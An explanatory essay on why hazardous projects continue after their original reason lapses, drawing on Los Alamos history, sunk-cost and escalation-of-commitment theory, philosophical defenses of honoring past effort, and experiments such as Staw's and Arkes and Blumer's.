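# Escalation of commitment and "technically sweet" problems: why hazardous projects are hard to abandon

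## What it means to continue after the reasons have gone

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By November 1944, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the head of an Allied intelligence mission had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for Britain that Christmas Eve because his reason for being there had gone. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the project tested its first bomb the following July.

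Scientists, companies and governments sometimes start dangerous work for a sincere reason and carry on after it has become a lapsed reason, meaning one that no longer holds. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, Rotblat asked why the many colleagues whose main motive had been Germany did not quit when that motive disappeared. One common answer to such questions is that people may feel bound by what they have already put in, which is part of what psychologists call escalation of commitment. Another is that the problem itself may hold their interest because it is what J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, later called "technically sweet".

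### The terms

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no decision can recover, such as the price of a nonrefundable concert ticket. If the ticket holder wakes up on the day of the concert with a heavy cold, the money is gone whether she goes or stays in bed, so she only has to decide which evening would be better. Economists generalize this into what can be called the forward-looking rule, that one should continue only if the future benefits exceed the future costs and harms. Now suppose a second person has the same cold and an equally good seat, but got the ticket free. If the person who paid is more likely to go, the difference is the sunk cost effect, a greater willingness to continue because of what one has spent, when the prospects are the same.

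Psychologists often study the effect with business stories. *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, a replication report on Hal Arkes's work, retells one he used in 1996. Participants imagined owning a company that had spent $40,000 on a tent project. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor brought out a better and cheaper product. The owner could pay to finish the project or sell it as it was for $5,000. Suppose finishing would cost another $5,000. Under the forward-looking rule, the project is worth finishing only if it would then bring in more than $10,000, which is the $5,000 she would spend plus the $5,000 she would turn down. The $40,000 is left out because it has already been spent.

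In Arkes's story, a person who chooses to finish may be thinking of the $40,000, or may simply dislike stopping so close to the end. The second motive is the completion effect, in which people become more willing to continue as a project nears its end, whatever anyone has spent on it. For example, someone may want to finish a stranger's jigsaw that has only six pieces left to place.

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after bad news about it, when stopping would be better. For example, a man pays for a new gearbox for his old car, and when the engine fails a month later he pays to fix that too, partly because he has already paid for the gearbox. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, give staying in a job one dislikes as another everyday example. They also list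 the three conditions that researchers usually require: the person has invested resources in a chosen course of action to reach a goal, later feedback indicates that the action is not achieving the goal, and the person has a real choice between continuing and withdrawing.

Writers differ on whether "escalation" implies a mistake. Dhanda and colleagues define it as continued commitment despite increasingly negative outcomes, which leaves open that the person might be right to continue. Kelly and Milkman's encyclopedia entry, *Escalation of Commitment*, is stricter and requires objective evidence that continuing is unwise. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) define it economically, as investing beyond the point where benefits equal costs. The stricter usage is more useful for judging hazardous work, but anyone who applies it has to show that stopping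 would have been better. A charge of bias also requires evidence about why the people involved did not stop, since a project can continue too long without bias. Radzicki and colleagues simulated how managers recommit resources to a project, and the simulated project overshot the break-even point even though none of the decisions contained an error.

Researchers look for escalation where people chose the original course, bear responsibility for it and see it go badly, but these three conditions are a poor guide to its causes. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reports a test, on 257 undergraduates, of whether escalation occurs only under these conditions. Responsibility and bad results each made escalation stronger, but it also occurred without them. This matters for the atomic bomb, because the technical news in the last months was mostly good.

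"Technically sweet" has no body of definitions comparable to the one for "escalation of commitment." It refers to a problem whose solution is so elegant and workable that people go ahead and build it. The same appeal can lead a programmer to spend a weekend automating a chore that takes her ten minutes a month. She isn't protecting an investment, because she had none when she started.

If the tent's owner decides badly, only she bears the loss. A hazardous project is one whose success could seriously harm people outside it. A small example is a farmer's well that is deep enough to empty his neighbors' wells, since the harm comes when the drilling goes to plan. A far larger one is the hydrogen bomb. In 1949, when it existed only on paper, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi advised the American government that a weapon so much more powerful than the bombs of 1945 would endanger all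 of humanity by its mere existence. Because strangers bear much of the loss from a hazardous project, the costs in the forward-looking rule include harms to people who have no part in the decision.

### Where the two ideas come from

Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet" is older than "escalation of commitment." In April 1954 a board of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American nuclear weapons program, questioned him to decide whether to restore his access to secret information. In the transcript, abridged by Polenberg (2002) in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he used the phrase to explain why scientists build a thing first and argue about what to do with it afterward. He was accounting for his own changed attitude to the hydrogen bomb once a workable design existed. He was also generalizing about his profession, under oath and with his reputation at stake,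 and he offered no evidence beyond the two bombs he had known at first hand.

Research on escalation of commitment began 22 years later, with a paper by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had students play a manager who must decide whether to put more money into a business division that has done badly. He cites social psychologists such as Elliot Aronson, Jack Brehm and Daryl Bem, who studied how people bring their attitudes into line with what they have already done. The self-justification explanation came out of that tradition, and psychologists have argued over it ever since. According to this explanation, people continue in order to show themselves or others that the first decision was right.

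The idea of technical sweetness came from a physicist's defense of his own record, and the idea of self-justification came from the psychology of attitudes, by way of management research. Self-justification should be strongest when a project is going badly, because only then does the first decision need defending, whereas sweetness should be strongest when the project is going well. Staw's successors have therefore written a lot about failing software systems and bad investments, but less about teams whose dangerous device is about to work.

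### Setbacks, failure, and success without a purpose

People use "carrying on regardless" for three situations that have little in common except that somebody in each thinks the work should stop, and this causes some of the confusion in the subject.

Sometimes people persist in a good project through setbacks. A medical student who fails a first-year exam and resits it has bad news, a past investment and a choice, the three conditions for an escalation situation, but she is probably right to go on. Setbacks are weak evidence about where a project will end up. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the 1954 board that every result on the hydrogen bomb had been discouraging until a series of test explosions began in the spring of 1951. After one of those tests, in May, he called the leading weapons scientists to a meeting in June, where Edward Teller, the physicist most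 committed to the weapon, presented a new approach. The first device exploded in November 1952. Anyone who had called the program a sunk cost trap before the tests would have been wrong about the engineering, though the physicists themselves disagreed about whether the country was better off for having the weapon.

In the classic case, people persist in a failing project. The car will keep breaking down, or the competitor's tent will keep outselling the company's own, so the forward-looking rule favors stopping. Nearly all research on escalation concerns such cases, where the people who carry on mostly hurt themselves, their employer or their investors.

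A project can also go well after its purpose has gone. A town might build a bypass to take a factory's trucks off the main street, only for the factory to close halfway through construction. The road is on time and within budget, and the contractor is doing excellent work, but there are no longer any trucks to divert. The usual warning signs are absent because missed deadlines and overspending measure progress toward the goal, not whether the goal still matters. The physicists at Los Alamos were in the same position at the end of 1944, but they were building something far more dangerous.

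The standard definition of escalation fits this last situation badly. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* traces escalation back to the moment when someone sets a goal, and places the decision to continue or stop later, after negative feedback. The physicists at Los Alamos had no such feedback in the winter of 1944. If their goal was a working bomb, the feedback was encouraging. If their goal was to deter Hitler from using one, the intelligence from Europe showed that he had no bomb to use, not that an American bomb would fail to deter him. Nobody's original decision looked foolish either, since the fear had been reasonable when they acted on it, so self-justification explains little here. The sunk cost effect and the completion effect could still operate, since neither depends on bad news, and so could fascination.

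### Telling attachment from a good reason

Continuing can still be right after the original reason has lapsed, because people may find a new reason that is sound. If the town expects a housing estate on the far side of the bypass, it should perhaps finish the road. At Los Alamos the obvious new reason was the war with Japan, and Rotblat reports that some colleagues stayed because they believed the bomb would end that war quickly and save American lives. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says the project's aim moved gradually from deterring Germany to building a weapon for first use, as attention shifted from Germany to Japan. This gradual shift is hard to interpret, because it could mean that people were responding sensibly to a changing war, or that the work continued through its own momentum and people found reasons for it afterward.

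The number of people who stayed doesn't settle the matter either, because people stay in jobs for many reasons. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren called Rotblat the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once a German bomb was out of the question. Rotblat mentions colleagues who thought the work should stop but feared that leaving would hurt their careers. In an interview for the oral history collection Manhattan Project Voices, the writer Priscilla McMillan attributed the lack of departures to the way Oppenheimer ran the laboratory. Ruling out a German bomb also didn't remove everyone's reason to continue. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

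Comparison would give better evidence. If past investment keeps a project going, people who have put a lot into it should be more willing to continue than people who have put in little, given the same prospects and facts. An experimenter can test this by changing only the amount spent, or only who made the first decision. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent is to compare insiders with a newcomer, such as a new chief executive or an outside reviewer, who looks at the same figures without the history. If the insiders are more enthusiastic, investment may still not be the reason, because they may know things about the project that the newcomer does not.

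If people continue because the problem fascinates them, their willingness to go on should rise when a clever solution appears, even if the stakes and the money spent stay the same. It should fall once the puzzle is solved, even if the device could still be improved. People who continue because of sunk costs have no particular reason to lose interest once the device works.

A new reason for continuing a project deserves more credit if people proposed it before the old one failed, and weighed it against stopping, than if it appeared only when it was needed. It also helps to ask whether the project would have continued if the new reason had failed too. If three justifications fail one after another and the plan never changes, they are probably not why the project continues. Even this test can mislead, since a project may have had several good reasons from the start and its leaders may have publicized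 only the most popular.

Most experiments cannot follow such a process. According to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, most research examines a single decision, although people in organizations often face the same troubled project repeatedly. No one type of study covers all of these tests, and the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, the records of organizations that carried on too long, the testimony of the nuclear weapons physicists, studies of what got projects stopped, and what AI researchers and companies have said and done.

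## Theory: when continuing is a mistake, and why people might do it anyway

### The rule in numbers

To apply the forward-looking rule, one needs the value V that finishing the project would bring, the cost C still to pay, and the expected harm H that finishing would do to people outside it. The rule is to continue only if

V − C − H > 0

Stopping is valued at zero here, so C has to include anything the team gives up by continuing, such as the chance to sell the unfinished work or do something better with its time. Past spending is not part of the calculation.

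Suppose a project costs 100 in total and its result is worth 150, in units that measure both money and harm. (This is a big simplification when the harm is people's deaths.) After the team has spent 80, the reason for the project lapses and the value of the result falls to 30. Leaving harm aside, the team should finish, because continuing is worth 30 − 20 = +10. People often test a doubtful project by asking whether they would start it today, but here that test gives the wrong answer, because starting from scratch would be worth 30 − 100 = −70. They should ask whether someone who was given the project four-fifths complete would pay 20 to finish it.

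Now suppose the finished product would also cause an expected harm of 25 to outsiders. Continuing is then worth 30 − 20 − 25 = −15, so the team should stop. The team was still right to start, because at the beginning the whole project was worth 150 − 100 − 25 = +25 with the same harm included.

Finally, suppose there is no harm to outsiders, but the value falls to 10 instead of 30. Continuing is worth 10 − 20 = −10. The scientist in charge would enjoy solving the last problem, though, and that enjoyment is worth 15 to her. If she counts it, continuing is worth +5.

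A person may therefore continue when she should stop for three reasons. She may count the 80, for example because she feels that finishing would save it. She may leave out the harm to others, which turns −15 into +10. Or she may count the pleasure of solving the problem, which turns −10 into +5. Only the first is the sunk cost error. A scientist who ignores the harm or counts the pleasure may agree that the 80 is gone, and may never have cared about it, so explaining the sunk cost error to her would not change her mind.

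The pleasure is a real benefit, and she could fairly count it if she were paying the 20 herself and nobody else got hurt, as people do with their hobbies. Counting it becomes a problem when a sponsor pays 20 for a result worth 10, or when strangers bear a harm. With the expected harm of 25 to outsiders, the total is −20 even after adding her pleasure.

The rule also makes late projects hard to stop, even when nobody makes an error, because C shrinks as the team spends. Once it has spent 95, a harmless result worth only 6 justifies finishing. People can exploit this. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed, after which "no one in their right mind will stop us." They call this reasoning irrational, and it is if it rests on the money already spent. But the strategy could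 also work on opponents who ignore sunk costs, because finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one. H doesn't shrink in the same way, because most of the harm from a dangerous device comes after it is finished. Near the end, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on V and H.

### Why people continue anyway

*Vicarious Entrapment* describes how self-justification can lead someone to keep investing in a failing project. A person who chose a project and feels responsible for it learns that it is going badly. She likes to think of herself as competent, so the news is uncomfortable. She could admit the mistake, or she could put in more money in the hope that the project recovers and proves her right. If this account is correct, a manager who inherits the project should feel less pull to continue than the one who chose it. Staw's 1976 experiment tested that prediction.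 One database lists two replications, of which one had mixed results and the other failed.

*A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) formalizes a similar idea. People in the model care about their ordinary payoff, but they also want their past and present choices to look like the best ones under some set of preferences they could adopt. If the past choice turned out well, they maximize the ordinary payoff, as in standard economic theory. If it turned out to be a mistake, they may adopt preferences that make it look sensible and then act on them. For example, a woman who has paid too much for a piano may decide that she is a musical person and practice because of it. The purchase only has to look wrong in hindsight, and may have been reasonable when she made it.

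A different account starts from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each additional loss hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler applied this to sunk costs in 1980, and Glen Whyte applied it to escalation in 1986. Arkes and Blumer retell Thaler's example of two friends with tickets to a football game on the day of a blizzard. One friend won his ticket and the other bought his.

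Suppose, for illustration, that losing x dollars causes √x units of pain. The ticket cost $9, sitting through the blizzard is as bad as losing $16, and the game would give 4 units of enjoyment. The friend with the free ticket gets 4 − 4 = 0 from going and 0 from staying home, so he is indifferent. The friend who paid is already down $9, so staying home feels like −3. If he goes, he combines the ticket and the blizzard into a $25 loss, which feels like −5, and the game brings him up to −1. He goes because the blizzard adds only 2 units of pain to the loss he already has, compared with 4 for his friend.

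The same curve leads people to gamble. Suppose that the project with 80 spent and 20 to go will bring in either 100 or nothing. Someone who considers only future costs and returns will continue if the chance of success is above 20%. Someone who measures gains and losses from her position before the project began sees stopping as a certain loss of 80, which feels like −8.9. If she finishes and fails, she has lost 100, which feels like −10, and if she succeeds, she is back at zero. She will therefore continue if the chance of success is above about 11%. At 15%, for example, she would pay 20 for an expected return of 15.

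Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, objects that people often feel the pull of sunk costs when there is nothing to win back, as when someone goes to an opera she no longer wants to see. Thaler's football example avoids this objection because it involves no gamble, but it works only if the man treats the ticket price and the hardship of the blizzard as a single loss, and it is not obvious why he should. Arkes and Blumer also thought that prospect theory left out the psychology of why people find a sure loss so painful.

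Arkes and Blumer's own explanation is that people don't want to appear wasteful. Stopping means admitting that the earlier money was wasted, and people can put off that admission by spending more. In 1981 a senator argued that ending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project that had already cost $1.1 billion, would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars." Arkes and Blumer accept that he may have had other motives, but he evidently expected the argument to persuade people. Unlike self-justification, a dislike of waste can affect people who had no part in the first decision. A new mayor, for example, may not want to leave her predecessor's bridge half built. But the dislike has limits, since, as Doody points out, people don't want to burn down their houses to get some use out of their fire insurance.

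People can also lose track of what the project was for. They choose a target that would serve their purpose, then spend years thinking mainly about the target, which remains when the purpose disappears. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) describes the philosopher Gilbert Harman's observation that people also actively adopt new ends to fit what they have already done, because they want their past efforts to have been useful. If the organizers cancel a marathon, a man who trained for it may find that he really wanted to run 26 miles by himself. Researchers have studied the desire to finish a project as a separate phenomenon, the completion effect.

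This kind of shift is hard to catch with the forward-looking rule because it changes V. If the team decides that a result worth 10 for the old purpose is worth 40 for a new one, continuing now passes the test. Whether the team is right depends on whether the new purpose would matter to someone who had never worked on the project.

Economists have explained how continuing a bad project can be rational for a manager who makes decisions with someone else's money and knows more about the project than the owners do. In a model from *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021), able executives choose the right project more often than others, but nobody knows which executives are able. If an executive privately learns that her project was the wrong choice, canceling it reveals this to everyone. If she continues, she looks for a while like the executives who chose well.

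Suppose the owners think there is an even chance that the executive is able. Able executives choose correctly 80% of the time and others 50%, and executives cancel four out of five of the projects they find to be wrong. By Bayes' rule, the owners should lower their estimate from 50% to 29% if they see a cancellation, and raise it to 58% if they see the project continue, since most continuing projects are good. An executive with a bad project therefore seems twice as likely to be able if she continues it, at the firm's expense. In the model, the truth comes out later and an executive who is still at the firm bears the consequences, so she also has a reason to leave first.

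### When the past can be a good reason

Economists usually argue that the past is fixed, so it cannot be a reason for doing anything now. The philosopher Thomas Kelly challenged this in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). He starts from a preference most people would find reasonable, that other people's sacrifices should not have been in vain. Whether they were in vain can depend on what happens afterward. If people worked for years on something valuable and can no longer complete it, someone who finishes it "redeems" their efforts. She doesn't change what they did, but she changes what it means, as the Prindle Institute (2022) puts it in a summary of the argument.

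Kauppinen (2020) defends a similar view in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, using an observation by the philosopher Arthur Danto. Nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because later events made that year the war's beginning. Kauppinen proposes that a past investment is sunk only if nothing one can do now or in the future will make a noteworthy difference to its value. The price of a concert ticket is sunk, and he agrees with economists that one should ignore it. His contrasting example is a lawyer who once struggled with addiction and must choose between two equally good jobs, one of which involves helping young people with the same problem. Taking that job would mean his bad years had taught him something useful, which seems a fair reason to prefer it.

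This is the best of the philosophical defenses, because it accepts that truly sunk costs don't matter. It adds the value of making past efforts worthwhile to the forward-looking rule, without bringing back the 80. But it is hard to decide which efforts deserve this, and in *Sunk Costs* (2004) the philosopher Brian Weatherson thought that Kelly needed a fuller account of it. His example was the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing the hitter Tony Clark long after he had shown that he wasn't worth his $5 million salary, even though playing him every day did not redeem the decision to hire him.

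Hazardous projects raise two further problems. First, finishing redeems past work only if the result is good, and a bad result can spoil that work instead. Kauppinen describes a biologist who spent nine years campaigning against a company's product and then considers a job there that would undo the campaign. Similarly, a physicist who helped build a bomb to deter Hitler might feel that its use on another country made his past work worse. Second, the people who worked on the project get the benefit of redemption, while outsiders bear the harm. In the worked example, redemption would have to be worth more than 15 to outweigh the loss, and even then it would be strange to tell the victims that they were endangered for the sake of the engineers' past efforts. Kauppinen limits his argument to a person's own interest, so it does not justify harming others.

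Sometimes a project's past losses are harms to other people. In *Moral Sunk Costs*, the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five people. If you pull a lever, there is an even chance that the trolley will stop safely. Otherwise it will go around a loop, kill one person, and head back toward the five. Suppose that saving five people justifies causing one expected death but no more. If you pull the lever and one person dies, should you pull it again?

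Someone who looks only forward will pull it again, and would do so even after a hundred deaths. Someone who sets a fixed limit on total harm will stop now, and would refuse to save the five even if the next pull put only a finger at risk. Lazar prefers a view between these, on which the reasons for saving the five weaken with each death but never vanish. The five have already had a fair chance, and other people have died to give it to them, but their lives are worth as much as before. On each of these views, earlier deaths either make no difference or count against continuing. People who say in wartime that they must fight on so that the dead won't have died in vain instead treat earlier deaths as a reason to continue. On the three views above, injuries from earlier tests of a hazardous project would be a reason for more caution, if they matter at all.

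Other defenses hold that it is useful to be someone who finishes things. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a tendency to honor sunk costs can help with self-control. A woman who wants to go to a concert on Saturday but expects to feel lazy that day can buy a ticket on Friday, knowing she'll hate to waste it. Her friends will also be more confident that she is coming. Nozick also thought that people who always follow through will be more careful about what they start.

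Doody cites a 1996 paper by Steele that criticizes this argument, largely for showing that the tendency is useful to have without showing that there is a good reason to go out on Saturday. Weatherson makes the more practical objection that honoring sunk costs is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, which works well until circumstances change. Circumstances have changed when the original reason for a project no longer holds, so a reputation for finishing is least useful when the case for stopping is strongest.

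Doody's own defense is also about reputation. He thinks people want to tell a flattering story about themselves, in which they didn't make a series of choices that left them worse off than they could have been. It is reasonable to care about this, since people choose colleagues partly on their record. Carrying on can help to hide a bad choice. He adds that other considerations can outweigh the desire for a flattering story. In private life, it may be worth sitting through a dull opera to avoid a small embarrassment, but avoiding embarrassment is a much weaker reason for building something that might kill people.

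McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that reacting to sunk costs is often rational because of information, reputation, or limits on money and time. In most such cases, past spending matters only for what it implies about the future.

Past effort and spending can affect whether it makes sense to continue, and the forward-looking rule already accounts for this as long as V and C are estimated honestly. A man who has searched nine of the ten rooms in his house for a lost ring should search the last one, because the ring is probably there. A builder known for finishing jobs gets more work. Someone who has spent most of his savings on one business may not be able to afford to start a better one.

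The economists Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, add that people forget. If a manager can't remember why she began a project, the amount she spent on it is some evidence that she once had a good reason. This reasoning is sensible for a half-forgotten project, but not when everyone remembers the reason and knows that it no longer holds.

Waiting for news can also justify continuing for a while. Arkes and Blumer discuss a person who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. Continuing to wait can be reasonable, because each minute makes it more likely that the bus is about to come. A project team may be waiting to learn whether the reason for the project has really lapsed. Suppose finishing takes another 20, and the result has a 20% chance of being worth 50 and an 80% chance of being worth nothing, for an average of 10. Finishing without waiting for the news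 is worth 10 − 20 = −10. But if the team can spend 2 to keep going until the news arrives, and then spend the other 18 only if the news is good, the plan is worth 0.2 × (50 − 18) − 2 = +4.4.

If the finished product has an expected harm of 25, the same plan is worth 0.2 × (50 − 18 − 25) − 2 = −0.6, so the danger outweighs the value of waiting. Often a team can also wait without working. If a pause costs little, the team can get the same news while the dangerous device stays unfinished.

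### When the project is succeeding

Most of these mechanisms were worked out for projects that are failing, and a hazardous project may be doing well. The difference shows up if one splits V and H into parts. Let p be the chance that the device works, W the good it would do if it worked, and D the harm it would do if it worked. Because a hazardous project does its harm by succeeding, both depend on p, and the rule becomes

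p × (W − D) − C > 0

In a typical escalation study, the bad news is about p, the chance of success, because the product doesn't sell or the software doesn't run. On a hazardous project, news like that would lower the expected harm along with the expected benefit. When a reason for the project lapses, W, the benefit of a working device, falls, and p may be rising at the same time. A successful test raises p, which is a reason to continue while W is larger than D, the harm a working device would do, but a reason to stop once W is smaller. If W is 10, D is 25 and C, the cost of finishing, is 20, continuing is worth −27.5 when the device has an even chance of working and −35 when it is certain to work. Engineers who have spent years treating successful tests as good news are unlikely to see the next one as a reason to stop.

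Self-justification explains little in cases like Los Alamos. The model in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* fits somewhat better, because a choice that was wise at the time can still look unnecessary in hindsight. Prospect theory gives no clear prediction, because it depends on what people measure progress against. A team that measures itself by technical milestones is ahead and will tend to avoid risk, while a sponsor who measures from the money spent is behind and may gamble.

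Chulkov and Barron's reputation model depends on the executive knowing something about the project that its owners don't. If everyone can see that the project no longer has a purpose, the owners learn nothing about her judgment when she cancels it, so she has no error to hide. She may still want credit for a working device, which she won't get if she stops.

The dislike of waste and the shift of goals can operate without bad news about the engineering, and they may be stronger when a project is going well. Abandoning a machine that would work seems more wasteful than abandoning one that wouldn't. The best-known story in Arkes and Blumer's paper has the same plot as the one about the tent, but with a plane that radar can't detect. It is closer to a lapsed reason than to a technical failure, because the engineering is sound and a competitor has made the plane pointless. But if the company finishes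 the plane, it loses only its own money. People's answers can therefore show whether they count sunk costs, but not whether they would also overlook a danger to strangers.

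## Experiments on sunk costs and personal responsibility

Most experiments on escalation build on two studies that people often cite for the same claim. Staw (1976) varied who had made the first decision and kept the money already spent the same, while Arkes and Blumer (1985) varied the money. People may defend their own choices or count sunk costs, and evidence against one tendency would not rule out the other.

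### Who made the first decision

Staw had 240 business students imagine that they were the financial vice president of a company with falling profits. The company was going to give an extra $10 million for research and development to either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Half of the students looked at ten years of financial figures and picked the division themselves. They wrote a short justification and put their names on the pages. The other half read that someone else in the company had already picked.

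The story then moved ahead five years. Some students read that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest read the opposite. Everyone had $20 million to divide between the two divisions as they liked.

Students who had made the first choice and then saw it go badly gave the division they had chosen about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the previously chosen division got between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million, a little less than half of the money available. The effect of bad results therefore depended on who had made the choice, which statisticians call an interaction.

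Giving $13 million to a failing division could be reasonable. The story leaves out what another million would earn in either division, and a division in trouble may have more to gain from research than a healthy one, so the forward-looking rule gives no definite answer. But the right amount is the same for a student who made the first choice as for one who inherited it, because both read the same figures. Students who had made the first choice gave the failing division almost $4 million more, nearly a fifth of the budget, and Staw attributed the difference to self-justification.

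Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2009. People who choose a division usually pick the one they prefer, while those who inherit a choice include many who would have picked the other. The people who chose may therefore be more willing to keep investing after a loss because they still prefer that division. When the researchers measured people's initial preferences, these accounted for the whole effect of responsibility.

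Sleesman and colleagues examined the preference explanation in a 2012 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. They found that initial preference had a small positive effect on escalation, too small to account for the effect of responsibility. They also found no difference in escalation between experiments in which people actually made the first decision and experiments that only asked them to imagine having made it. Sleesman and colleagues counted this against the preference explanation, because people who actually choose should like their choice more. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) points out that the result counts equally against the responsibility explanation, since people who actually choose should also feel more responsible.

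### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing the effect. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) tested people who had made the first choice and received bad news, the group in which escalation should be strongest. They saw no escalation. Some types of people cut the funding of the division they had chosen, and others divided the money about equally.

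Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated the original materials into Polish and ran the experiment with 365 people, about 50% more than in 1976. On average, participants gave somewhat more to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly. Whether they had chosen the division themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of responsibility and bad results that had produced the 1976 finding (p = 0.70). Only 40 participants split the money evenly, a possible sign that they weren't trying because the money was imaginary, and the results were nearly identical without them.

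This is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could have gone undetected because an interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference between two groups. Białek and colleagues also left out the written justification, reasoning that writing about a choice helps people remember the details, which could influence the second decision for reasons unrelated to escalation. But if people escalate to justify themselves, asking them to write a justification could plausibly trigger escalation, and the original effect may have depended on it.

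Other attempts have also had mixed results. Białek and colleagues mention a 1994 experiment by Schoorman and colleagues that found escalation in simulated management decisions, and a 1993 experiment by Armstrong and colleagues that did not find it in marketing decisions. They also mention a 2017 comparison in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not. Dhanda and colleagues preregistered their replication, committing to a plan before collecting the data, and found partial support for Staw's result.

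*Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the standard procedures of experimental economics, in which people usually earn real money that depends on their choices. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they were responsible for the first investment. Responsibility therefore made some difference, but this is a weaker finding than a general tendency to keep investing in one's own failures.

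These results suggest that responsibility sometimes affects later decisions, but less reliably than the 1976 experiment implied. Sleesman and colleagues' meta-analysis is not strong evidence against this, because it came out before the larger replications, and pooling published experiments can exaggerate an effect if researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no effect.

### Playing for money

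The strongest recent evidence that responsibility matters comes from *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, in which people at a German university played simplified poker against a computer for small cash bonuses. They could see both players' cards, so there was no bluffing, and at each stage they either paid to reveal another shared card or gave up the round.

In one experiment, 51 people each played 100 rounds. They started half of the rounds themselves, and in the other half the computer had already placed some bets for them. The researchers calculated the chance of losing at every point, which let them compare decisions with the same prospects. People were more likely to keep betting when they had placed the earlier bets themselves, especially when the chance of losing was high.

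The researchers suspected that people might distrust bets that a computer had placed at random, so they changed the game for another 49 people. Each round now began with 150 points and had two bets. The first cost 50 points and the second cost the remaining 100. Someone who quit after the first bet kept 100 points, and someone who placed the second bet got 300 if she won and nothing if she lost, apart from rare ties. If p is the chance of losing, the second bet is worthwhile when

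300 × (1 − p) > 100

which means when p is below two thirds. With an even chance of losing, the bet is worth 150 points on average, so she should place it. With an 80% chance of losing, it is worth only 60, so she should quit. The 50 points already spent make no difference.

In some rounds the player made the first bet. In others, a computer adviser made it. The players knew that one adviser, Random, bet by chance and the other, Maximize, bet only when the odds were favorable. People were most likely to place the second bet after their own first bet, less likely after Maximize's, and least likely after Random's. They trusted their own first bet more than Maximize's even when the cards gave them the same chance of winning.

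The researchers also measured preferences before the game by showing each person all 150 opening hands and asking her to mark the ones she would bet on. People were more likely to continue with hands they had marked, but responsibility still had an effect after the researchers controlled for this. That counts against Schulz-Hardt's explanation but doesn't quite rule it out, because a yes-or-no answer is only a rough measure of how much someone likes a hand. A person who later places a real bet on a hand has shown slightly more enthusiasm for it than her earlier answer recorded.

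Players stayed in too often with bad cards and gave up too often with good ones. Responsibility made them more likely to continue whatever they held, so the first mistake became more common and the second less common. Feeling responsible for a project may therefore lead a scientist to persist sensibly through discouraging results, but also to persist when she should stop. In a further experiment with 80 people, players were more likely to continue when the game presented the outcomes as losses instead of gains, as prospect theory predicts.

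Few other experiments on responsibility have involved real consequences. In a 1998 experiment by Kirby and Davis, people used a strategy to solve anagrams and could then pay to continue with it. Those who had picked the strategy themselves paid more. However, all participants received the same false feedback, and although they were told that their earnings would buy raffle tickets, the experimenters gave everyone the same number. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral used real incentives in 2020 and found no effect of responsibility, but their participants made the first investment without knowing its cost or chance of success. They may therefore not have felt that the choice reflected much on them.

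### How much people have already spent

In Arkes and Blumer's best-known experiment on sunk costs, the Ohio University theater box office sold season tickets to the first 60 buyers at randomly assigned prices. Some paid the full $15, some got $2 off and some got $7 off. During the first half of the season, the full-price buyers attended about 4.1 of the five plays on average, and each discount group attended about 3.3. In the second half, the difference was no longer reliable.

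This remains a valuable experiment because the tickets were real, the prices were random and the buyers didn't know that anyone was studying their attendance. Oddly, people who saved $2 went no more often than people who saved $7, although they had paid $5 more. If attendance depended only on the amount spent, the $2 group should have fallen between the full-price group and the $7 group. Perhaps any discount makes a ticket feel like less of a commitment, or makes the plays seem less worth seeing. The effect also faded, which suggests that a payment influences people less as time passes. This matters for projects that last for years.

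The story of the radar-evading plane produced a much larger difference. The imaginary company had spent $10 million and the plane was 90% finished when the better rival appeared. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) would have spent the remaining research money on finishing it. Another 60 people considered a similar plane and competitor, but with no earlier spending, and only 10 (17%) would have put their last $1 million of research funds into it. As with the tent, the completion effect could explain some of the gap.

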